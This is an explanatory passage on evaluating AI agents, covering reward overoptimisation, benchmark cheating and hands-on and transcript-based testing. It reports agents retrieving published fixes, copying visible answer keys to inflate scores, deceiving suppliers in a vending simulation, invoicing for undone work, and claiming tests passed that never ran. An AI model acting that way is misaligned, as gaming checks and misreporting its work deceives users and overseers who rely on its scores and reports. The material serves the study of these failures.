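Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The true reward then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 responses. With 60,000 responses, the true reward falls to 0.66, even though the proxy score has kept rising.

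Gao and colleagues attribute the two parts of the curve to different Goodhart effects. Random error in the proxy makes selection less effective, which lowers α, but in their simple model of such error the true reward keeps rising. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. For instance, longer answers might be better among ordinary responses, and the reward model may learn to favour length. But the top-scoring response among thousands can be so long that the extra length no longer makes it better.

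The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after seeing all the results. But their "true" reward was another model's score, so the experiment did not account for errors in that model's scores.

When models are optimised by reinforcement learning, which adjusts their weights to earn more reward, the curve in Gao and colleagues' experiments becomes d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It too used a model to judge quality, measuring how often GPT-4 preferred the result.

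Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the best achievable gain depends on the data used to build the proxy. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the gain grows with the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation is useless or harmful. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

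This form fits the measurements well (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), but plain log M fits almost as well (0.990). The exact formula is therefore less certain than the finding that returns diminish quickly.

These experiments used reward models to score single responses, so a coding team cannot use the constants to calculate when to stop. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curve might not hold for stronger ones.

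### Agents that look up the answer

Coding agents can now pass benchmark tasks in ways that those older models could not. On SWE-bench and related benchmarks, for instance, they can look up the published fix while they work. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor measured this by having an auditing agent read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8, at its "max" reasoning setting, on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditing agent was not told which trials had passed. It found that in 63% of the successful trials the model had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the web and sometimes from the project history stored with the task.

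Cursor then removed the project history, blocked the internet except for approved sites that supply software packages, and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Opus 4.8 apparently solved most of the trials in the 63% another way when it could not look up the published fix, though it may have remembered some fixes from training. Those trials make up about 55% of all the tasks, so if it had needed to look up the fix in every one, its score would have dropped to about 32%.

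On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages, Cursor published results for more models:

| Model and reasoning setting | Standard environment | Strict environment | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
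| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 15 points in the standard environment and by 6 in the strict one. More than half of the apparent progress disappears, but the newer model is still better. Composer 2.5 ranks above both GPT models in the standard environment but falls below them in the strict one.

The drop may overstate the cheating, because the strict environment also prevents an agent from reading documentation online. The results also depend on the prompt. Jain notes that the model tried to find the answer more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping. Cursor has a commercial interest in promoting its private benchmark over public ones, but it also published the large drop for its own model.

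The AI company Poolside had a similar experience while training its model Laguna M.1. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, reports that the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by about 20% over a weekend, to roughly 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not risen in the same way.

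The agent had been finding reference solutions in the stored project history. After Poolside removed the later history, transcripts showed the agent looking for solutions on the web. Training had rewarded it for passing the tests, regardless of how it passed them.

Some cases were harder to classify. In a Terminal-Bench computer graphics task, an agent found a program for a similar problem on its author's website and used it as inspiration without copying it. Adams and colleagues point out that relating a new problem to a solved one is an important part of software engineering. Benchmark designers have to specify whether they are testing that skill or the ability to work without it.

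### A visible score and a hidden one

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, tested what agents do when a user keeps asking for a higher score. They built 34 machine-learning tasks from Kaggle competitions. In each task, the agent had to improve a program that made predictions, such as which passengers survived the Titanic. The agent's workspace contained the correct answers for a public evaluation set. After each of up to 30 rounds, the user reported the public score and demanded a better one. The researchers also calculated a private score on examples that the agent could not see.

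They ran 13 agents three times on every task, 1,326 runs in all. In 403 of these, or 30%, the agent used the public answers to raise the visible score without a matching improvement in its method. (The number is 462 in the paper's conclusion, but 403 in its abstract and results.) This happened at least once on every task and with 12 of the 13 agents. The GPT models did it in 61.0% of their runs and the Claude models in 27.3%. GPT models mostly copied the answers into their predictions, while Claude models more often trained on them.

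On a task that required locating characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 ended with a perfect public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00. The gap was smaller on a simpler task in a preliminary study, where all ten runs reached 100% on the public examples while private accuracy stayed near 81%.

Better agents exploited the score more. Chen and colleagues ranked the agents by their private scores after five rounds and found a correlation of 0.77 between rank and rate of exploitation. They tested only 13 models from four families, so the correlation could partly reflect differences between companies' training methods.

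The user's tone also affected how often runs exploited the score. With encouraging requests, three of 12 runs had done so by the fifth round. With demanding ones ("This still is not enough!!!"), nine had. With hostile messages that included swearing, five had, so more pressure did not always lead to more exploitation.

Explicit instructions made a larger difference. Under the standard prompt, agents had exploited the score in all 12 runs by the end. That fell to nine runs when the prompt described the answers as part of a held-out test, and to one when it prohibited using them for training, tuning or prediction. Twelve runs per setting are too few for precise rates, but a drop from 12 to one is unlikely to be chance.

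The experiment made cheating unusually easy because the answers were in the workspace and the standard prompt did not forbid using them. Its 30% figure therefore does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But a user who watches only one score and keeps asking the agent to raise it creates much the same conditions.

### Human approval as a target

Goodhart's law still applies when people's opinions replace the tests. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of language models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for one, and a statistical model converts the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the score of the version they released. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta before the launch of its Llama 4 models.

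Publishing the best of many scores produces the same winner's curse as choosing the best of many prompts. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Arena, which runs the ranking, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company still gains from the noise if it can publish the higher of two scores. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said new votes would then remove it. The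 simulations are weak evidence for any particular number, so Arena's estimate is more credible on this point.

Arena also said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any company test as many versions as the system could handle. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Willison, a software developer and blogger, complained that Arena's initial response avoided the main issue, which was that companies could hide their lower scores.

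New votes correct for luck but not for a model that has learned to please the voters. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update because it flattered users, even though people who tried it had liked it. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Arena data. Raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a language model as its judge, so the result does not establish a similar gain among human voters. It still suggests that a model can improve on Arena-style prompts without improving much elsewhere.

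Most of Singh's team worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies the team criticised. The team disclosed that it had also submitted models to the ranking.

### What the remedies fix

Stricter environments stop the shortcuts a team already knows about. Cursor's simple changes revealed a 14-point difference on SWE-Bench Pro. But many tasks need internet access. Poolside tried blocking GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and found that its own evaluation software needed the site to install components. Agents also searched web archives and other code collections. A team that blocks the whole web tests a different agent from the one its customers use.

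Hidden tests help when an agent exploits information about the visible tests. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the private score exposed copied answers immediately. But if the original fix is online, an agent can find it and use it to pass a hidden test.

A test that rejects valid solutions will still accept a copy of the original fix, so repairing faulty tests, such as those OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, removes one advantage of cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, reports that nine of its 154 hard programming problems have either a grader that accepts only one of several valid outputs or tests that contradict the problem description.

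Using several measures helps if they have different weaknesses. Poolside became suspicious because one score rose and the others did not. Two benchmarks built from public bug fixes would have been less useful, because an agent could have raised both scores by searching for the published fixes. If a team adds its measures together and optimises the total, the agent may improve whichever part is easiest to raise.

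Instructions are easy to add, and a clear rule makes it fair to penalise an agent that breaks it. Poolside told its agent not to copy online solutions or code from elsewhere in the project history, which reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it. This result is less impressive than Chen and colleagues' drop from 12 runs to one, but Poolside was testing a version that was especially prone to cheating.

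Reading transcripts can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to block. Cursor and Poolside both used language models for much of the reading. Chen and colleagues compared their LLM judge with human reviewers on 214 rounds of work, and it agreed with the majority of reviewers on 197. It missed 15 cases of exploitation and wrongly reported two, so the true number of exploitative runs may be higher than 403. Adams and colleagues add that a judge written to detect known shortcuts will miss new ones, and they still have people review samples.

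A team can also update the proxy before optimisation goes too far. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplified assumptions, collecting new human feedback and retraining the reward model k times during reinforcement learning would raise the final true reward by βd log k. Retraining would reduce the loss from extremal effects but leave the regressional error in α unchanged. They did not test this prediction.

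### When a good proxy does improve the work

Teams optimise scores all the time, and many of their agents do improve. Opus 4.8 still scored higher than Opus 4.6 after Cursor blocked the shortcuts. Every step before the peak of the over-optimisation curve also improves the true result. A proxy that is hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense can still be useful for a long time.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome of optimising a proxy depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. The paper distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong one, where it becomes harmful. Harm is more likely when the errors have a long tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

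Suppose a grader is usually accurate to within a few points, but one in 1,000 candidate versions of an agent uses a shortcut to score 100% while accomplishing nothing. A team that tests ten candidates has a 1% chance of including such a version, so picking the highest score will nearly always give it a good agent. If the team tests 1,000 independent candidates, the chance rises to 63%, and the highest score will probably belong to a useless version. The grader is equally accurate on an average candidate in both cases. If its errors never exceeded a few points, the larger search would be safe.

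*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more practically than Skalse and colleagues do. The proxy must correlate with the true objective under a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving before optimisation. Hacking occurs only if the optimised agent does worse on the true objective than the base policy. By this definition, an agent whose score rises by 10 points while its true performance rises by 2 has not hacked the proxy, although its developers would still be wrong to advertise a 10-point improvement.

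The correlation describes the base policy's behaviour, so it may not hold for an agent that behaves very differently. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this makes extremal failures hard to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual are an example. Open internet access barely affected Opus 4.6's score, so a team using that model could reasonably have trusted the standard environment. If the team had then switched to Opus 4.8 in the same environment, the new model's score would have been inflated by up to 9 points.

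## Testing an agent by using it

Removing a benchmark's shortcuts makes its score more reliable, but the score still reflects only what the grader checks. A person using the agent can react to anything it does, such as editing files it had no reason to touch or asking four questions before starting a two-minute job.

Hands-on assessment takes several forms, which are good at finding different problems:

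| Form | What happens | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own tasks | A developer gives the agent work they know well | Wrong assumptions about the project, needless edits |
| Dogfooding | Staff use their own company's product every day | Irritations that build up over weeks |
| Expert review | A specialist examines the finished work | Mistakes that look correct to anyone else |
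| Side-by-side comparison | Two versions get the same request | Small differences in clarity, style or effort |
| Long trial in a real setting | The agent does a job for weeks, with real users | Problems involving memory, money or other people |

Dogfooding, in which a company's staff use its agent for their own work, takes little extra effort because they have to do the work anyway, but they learn to work around the agent's weaknesses. A side-by-side comparison makes small differences easier to see, but the better version may still be bad.

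Who does the testing also matters. A practitioner working on voice control for cars told van der Maden and colleagues about sessions in which people thought aloud while using the system. Sometimes the system did something only roughly related to the request, and the user was delighted while the technical staff saw a bug.

### What people look for

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about how they judge language models. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested one. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work (74%) and comparing the outputs of different models (65%). About 45% gave deliberately vague instructions to see how the model handled them. When asked what matters most in a response, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with their workflow.

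Of those who answered the question, 86% had at least once found that a model felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested. This doesn't mean that impressions and scores usually disagree. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how closely their impressions matched benchmark results, half of the respondents chose 5 or 6.

The respondents most often said that benchmarks fail to measure fit with their workflow (61%), followed by style (41%), handling of vague requests (34%), consistency (32%), and trustworthiness and safety (27%). A coding agent could fit a workflow poorly by submitting one enormous change to a team that reviews code in small pieces. An agent handles vague requests well if it asks a question when it needs to and otherwise makes a sensible guess. Trust depends partly on whether the agent reports its work accurately. A user who catches it claiming to have run tests that it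 never ran will have to check all its later reports.

Tests can also miss needless actions. An agent that reads 40 files to change one label can pass the same tests as an agent that reads two. Once someone notices the problem, a team can often add a check for it, as FrontierCode does by limiting the files a change may touch.

Only 10% of the volunteers had a consistent set of test prompts, while 51% improvised. People who improvise can't easily tell whether a new model is better than the previous one or just got easier tasks. The volunteers came from social media and 47% described themselves as AI experts, so the percentages don't describe users in general.

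Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used language models to extract each test and its criteria, then checked the results by hand. They concluded that people personalise what they test, including the type of task, its context and how much the prompt leaves unsaid. People also personalise how they judge the response, with criteria that include clarity, mental effort and how hard the model is to steer. Two people can therefore disagree about a model because they gave it different work or because they wanted different things from the same answer. The researchers selected the 40 comparisons for variety, so we can't use them to estimate how common any of this is.

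### Changing the prompt and the judge

Itzhak and colleagues then tested whether these personal choices change which model comes out ahead. They invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and gave each a set of weighted preferences. They had a language model rewrite short Python problems as each user might ask them. One problem is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit. In the rewrites, the beginner also wants a plain-language explanation of each part of the code, while the advanced developer wants only the code and a very brief note.

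A correct solution always beat an incorrect one. Otherwise, LLM judges compared the two responses according to the user's preferences. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, on 100 problems:

| User | Original prompt | Neutral rewrite | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
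| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The original prompts were the same for every user, so the difference between 3% and 91% comes from the criteria. GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code like a tutor. When the beginner's prompt asked for an explanation, GPT-5.1 usually won. Neutral rewrites, which changed the wording but added nothing about the user, had little effect.

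GPT-5.1's win rate against the older GPT-4o also rose from 9% to 94% for the beginner and from 16% to 77% for the intermediate learner. The shifts were much smaller between two Qwen models of different sizes. A tester who wants detailed explanations but uses short benchmark-style prompts could therefore reject a model that would have explained its code if asked.

The experiment used single requests for short pieces of code, so it did not test agents working over many steps. It also relied heavily on language models. GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts, was one of the models compared and served as one of the judges, although using a Qwen model to rewrite the prompts gave mostly similar results. Some rewrites added requirements that were not in the original problem. One version for the researcher asked the function to return extra data, so a model could win by providing it.

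Six graduate students checked 32 of the comparisons. They agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but agreement was low on the eight comparisons with personalised prompts. The evidence that different users prefer different answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that personalised prompts reverse the ranking.

### Knowing that something is wrong but not what to change

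Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, and 12 said they started with informal "vibe checks". Some of these checks were quite systematic. The maker of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, considered whether each reply sounded like that character, and recorded marks out of ten in a spreadsheet. Another practitioner tried prompts by hand to find out what to look for, then generated a larger set of responses for users to rate.

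But 17 of the 19 had trouble turning their findings into improvements, which van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. One team's chatbot seemed fine to them, but a young Black woman who tested it found it patronising. The team accepted the criticism but couldn't tell whether to change the prompt's tone, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation.

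A team can also have a score and not know how to act on it. One practitioner's company measured groundedness, which is how well the retrieved documents supported a chatbot's answers. When the practitioner asked what the company would do about a score of 0.5, the best answer was that it would monitor the trend.

The cause of a failure is often hard to find because the parts of the system affect each other. If a coding agent keeps editing the wrong file, the fault could be in the model, the search tool, an instruction in the prompt or a note saved from an earlier session. The transcript can narrow down the possibilities by showing where the agent first went wrong.

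Van der Maden and colleagues recommend three practices based on what worked for some of the teams:

- For each part of the system, write down its most likely failure, how the team will detect it and what the team could adjust.
- Keep a shared log of observations, and ask experts why an output is bad as well as whether it is.
- Change one thing at a time and record the result.

The last practice can miss improvements that need two changes together, so LangChain lets one step combine a prompt change with a tool change. Van der Maden and colleagues did not test their recommendations, and they relied on what people told them rather than observing those people at work.

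### A real shop and a simulated one

A long trial can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench, then worked with Anthropic to put an agent in charge of a real shop.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the project's first phase, in which an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent chose products, set prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees, while people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves. The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold for $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Customers also talked it into discounts, and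 it sold tungsten cubes, a craze among the staff, at a loss.

Anthropic's second report titled *Project Vend* (2025) covers a more successful phase. The agent got newer models, a web browser, customer records and a display of what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer.

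Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop may have made money despite the second agent. Several changes overlapped, and customers were also getting tired of asking for discounts, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from each cause.

Some of the failures would have been hard to anticipate. An employee asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Both agents were enthusiastic until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

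Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, keep the machine stocked and pay $2 a day for the location. The agent's score is its final bank balance. Sales depend on factors such as price, season and weather. Andon Labs added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, based on its experience with real machines.

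The simulation can put many models through the same kind of year several times, which a real shop can't do. On a leaderboard from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra averaged a final balance of $15,515 over five runs, compared with $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. But the balance doesn't show how an agent made its money. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments, and GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, kept goods it had not paid for.

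Agents have done much worse when starting real businesses. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three models each started five online businesses. All 15 lost money. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each business started with $1,000 and ran for a little over three days:

| Model | Average loss per business | Total sales |
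|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three. Astra also interpreted a rule about delivering within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Someone looking for an agent to run a business might reasonably prefer Fable 5.2, which at least found buyers.

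These losses don't show that Vending-Bench scores are meaningless, because three days is a short time to recover the cost of advertising, and the agents had to invent a business as well as run it. But other real trials have also gone badly. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that earned nothing in 72 hours. One of them sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent running a café in Stockholm took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent over $16,000. Some of that spending was on set-up, but the agent also ordered canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

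Andon Labs is more positive about the original vending business. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), co-founder Lukas Petersson doubts that humans could do much better than the agent now running the machine at Anthropic. His company runs the machine, and the article gives no financial accounts to support his view. Andon Labs' earlier *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help.

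### Developers who felt faster

People can misjudge even how long their own work takes. In a trial METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

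Before the trial, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they took 80 minutes with it, when they took 119.

Random assignment matters because developers would otherwise choose AI for the tasks where they expect it to help. The trial does not explain why they felt faster, but it may be because waiting for a model takes less effort than writing code, so the time seems shorter.

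The 19% figure is not a good guide to current agents, since it comes from 16 people using early-2025 tools on projects they already knew. METR's follow-up results, reported in February 2026, pointed towards a speed-up. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for returning developers and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers the newer estimates unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. If AI helps most with those tasks, the trial missed some of the largest gains. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task.

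The first trial is still a good reason to time the work. A developer who says a new agent saves an hour a day may be right, but feeling faster is weak evidence for that.

### What 20 good runs can show

Suppose an agent deletes a file it should have kept in 2% of its runs. If the runs are independent, a tester who runs it 20 times has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of never seeing the problem. If customers then run the agent 1,000 times a day, it will wrongly delete files in about 20 of those runs.

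The same arithmetic shows how little a clean trial proves. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of 20 runs without a fault is (1 − p)^20. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

Twenty clean runs give 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 14%. Lowering that limit to 2% takes 149 clean runs. For larger trials, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

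These limits also hold only if the test tasks resemble the agent's real work. Twenty successful login fixes are little evidence of how well the agent handles payments.

Small samples cause similar trouble in side-by-side comparisons. If two versions are equally good and a tester picks a winner on each of ten tasks, the new version has a 17% chance of winning at least seven.

A small trial is much better at showing that a fault exists than at showing that it is rare. If the agent wrongly deletes even one file, that is enough reason to look for the cause.

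### Expectation, novelty and the choice of testers

Testers usually know which version is new, and they may have spent weeks building it. This can affect what they notice and how readily they excuse a mistake. METR blinded the reviewers in its maintainer study, and a team comparing two versions can do the same by hiding the version names and randomising the order. The agent's speed or writing style may still reveal which version it is, so the team should also ask testers to guess which one they used. If testers nearly always guess correctly, the blinding has failed.

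Novelty can distort a trial in either direction. People may forgive a new agent's faults because it is exciting, or they may try unusually hard to break it. Anthropic's employees spent months trying to trick the shop agent, then began to lose interest. Anthropic therefore let Wall Street Journal journalists test the agent, and they talked it into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). If Anthropic had relied only on its own staff, it could have mistaken their boredom for an improvement in the agent.

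Neither group was typical of the people who use a vending machine. Anthropic acknowledges this about its staff, who asked for tungsten cubes unusually often. Testers like these are good at finding weaknesses but can't show how often ordinary customers would exploit them. Developers who try only requests they expect to work can miss those weaknesses.

The way people test an agent also affects which failures they find. About 25 journalists at Fortune tried an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg reports that it rejected a forged letter meant to make it approve a forbidden order. But it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived together, and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. One person making one request at a time would probably have missed these failures.

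A fixed task list makes it harder to favour one version by choosing tasks that suit it. The team should write the list before trying the new version and include dull work, vague requests and some tasks that the old version handled well. Both versions should then do the same tasks.

Before they start, testers should also write down what they expect and what result would be bad enough to reject the new version. For example, a developer might predict that it will finish 15 of 20 tasks and save ten minutes on each. Writing this down makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result by praising the agent's friendly tone. Unexpected observations are still useful, but the team should check them on new tasks, because a tester who compares two versions on 20 qualities will probably find a difference somewhere by luck.

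## Turning transcripts and opinions into measurements

Suppose a tester catches an agent claiming to have run tests it never ran. To find out how common this is, and whether the next version does it less often, the team has to define the fault clearly enough for others to recognise it, then check many transcripts for it. People read the transcripts at first, and a language model later takes over most of the reading.

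### Reading transcripts and sorting the failures

People need to read some transcripts themselves because a score can move for a reason nobody would guess. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, based on a talk by Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra, gives an example. Buleandra tested a newer model as a data analyst, and it beat its predecessor by nine points. Before sending the result to Anthropic's researchers, Buleandra opened the transcripts. The newer model tended to add LIMIT, a clause that caps how many rows a database query returns, and the clause happened to avoid a defect in the evaluation harness. Once Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the gain disappeared. Arize sells tools for inspecting transcripts, so it has a commercial interest in this story, but the example is still a good reason to compare both versions' transcripts before announcing a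 gain.

Nobody can read every transcript from a large evaluation. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) notes that some evaluations now use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling both passes and failures, tasks whose results vary between trials, trials that hit a limit, and successes with suspiciously few steps. A team also needs some transcripts chosen at random, because a targeted search mostly finds the problems it was designed to find.

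*AI Evals*, a guide by Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach evaluation to engineers and product managers, suggests starting with about 100 varied transcripts. Someone who understands the users should read at least 30 of them before asking an AI agent to suggest possible failures, because the agent's guesses could bias the reader. The reader writes a plain note about anything that would bother a user, even if the model is not to blame, and leaves the search for causes until later. In a long transcript, the earliest mistake is usually the most useful one to note, because it may have caused the later ones.

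The reader then groups similar notes. "Said the tests passed, but never ran them" and "reported the bug as fixed after an error message" might both go under "misreports its own work", while "changed 14 files for a one-line fix" belongs under "needless edits". Husain and Shankar advise continuing until new transcripts stop adding or changing categories. Their numbers are rules of thumb from practice, and a complicated agent may require reading more transcripts.

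Counting the notes in each group helps the team decide what to fix first. The counts estimate how common each failure is only if the team chose the transcripts at random. If half of them came from customer complaints, misreporting will probably look more common than it is.

Many failures need no further measurement. If an agent's answers are too long because the prompt never asked for short ones, the team can add that instruction. A program can check for other failures, for instance by searching the transcript for a command that runs the tests. Deciding whether the agent's final report would mislead a user takes judgement, so this kind of failure needs a rubric.

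### Criteria that change as people grade

People often don't know what they want until they have seen some output, so a rubric written before any grading may need to change. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen to grade lists of names that a model had extracted from tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, generates several graders for each, and keeps the graders that best match the user's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts.

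Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first rejected any list with an entry that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to accept a list if most entries were. One of the two also gave bad grades to output they considered acceptable, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

People can also agree on a criterion's wording but mean different things by it. All nine participants had a rule against hashtags. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave the company out, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same grader, which checked for the "#" character and matched only the second person's grades.

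Shankar and colleagues suspect that grading criteria may never settle, because people adapt their criteria to the output they see, and a new model or prompt will produce different output. Their participants did not grade for long enough to test this, and the task was much simpler than judging an agent's work.

Dubois and colleagues had the same problem with agents. They built an LLM judge to detect when an agent refused a cybersecurity task. When they compared its verdicts with human labels, they noticed that some models gave up, claiming that the challenge was impossible or the computer was faulty. They expanded their definition of an indirect refusal to include this. The new definition is probably more useful, but refusal rates measured with it can't be compared with earlier ones unless someone regrades the old transcripts.

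A team can revise its criteria while it explores, but it should finalize them before comparing two versions of an agent. Otherwise, it may relax a criterion when grading the version it hopes is better.

### Pass or fail, and a second reader

Husain and Shankar recommend a pass-or-fail verdict for each type of failure instead of a rating from 1 to 5. Graders may disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, and a grader who can't decide can choose the middle. A pass-or-fail question forces a decision and makes disagreements easy to find. They also argue that ratings need larger samples to detect a difference. That depends on the graders, because a scale used consistently carries more information than a yes or no.

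Anthropic argues for partial credit because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer's identity but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. Separate pass-or-fail checks for each step can record this progress without a 1-to-5 scale. Dubois and colleagues consider the best scoring format an open question. In their experience, LLM judges may be more reliable with yes-or-no questions and sometimes cluster their ratings around particular values.

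A rubric for "misreports its own work" might fail any run whose final message claims an action that isn't in the transcript or omits an error the user needs to know about. It should include examples of passes and failures, especially close calls. It should specify, for instance, whether a run fails if the agent ran half of the tests and wrote "tests pass".

Two people should then grade the same transcripts without seeing each other's grades. If they disagree, the rubric may be ambiguous, or one of them may have missed something. Husain and Shankar prefer to give one trusted expert the final say, while Dubois and colleagues want several graders for subjective qualities. A team can do both by using a second reader to find unclear wording and letting the expert decide how to fix it.

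### Building and checking the judge

An LLM judge usually starts as a prompt containing the rubric, a few graded examples and a transcript. Husain and Shankar advise collecting 100 to 200 human verdicts for each type of failure and dividing them into three groups:

- The training set, 10% to 20% of the transcripts, supplies examples for the prompt.
- The development set, 40% to 45%, shows where the judge disagrees with people, so the team can revise the prompt.
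- The test set, the remaining 40% to 45%, measures the finished judge once.

The test set has to stay separate because a prompt can overfit to the development set, just as an agent's harness can overfit to its tasks.

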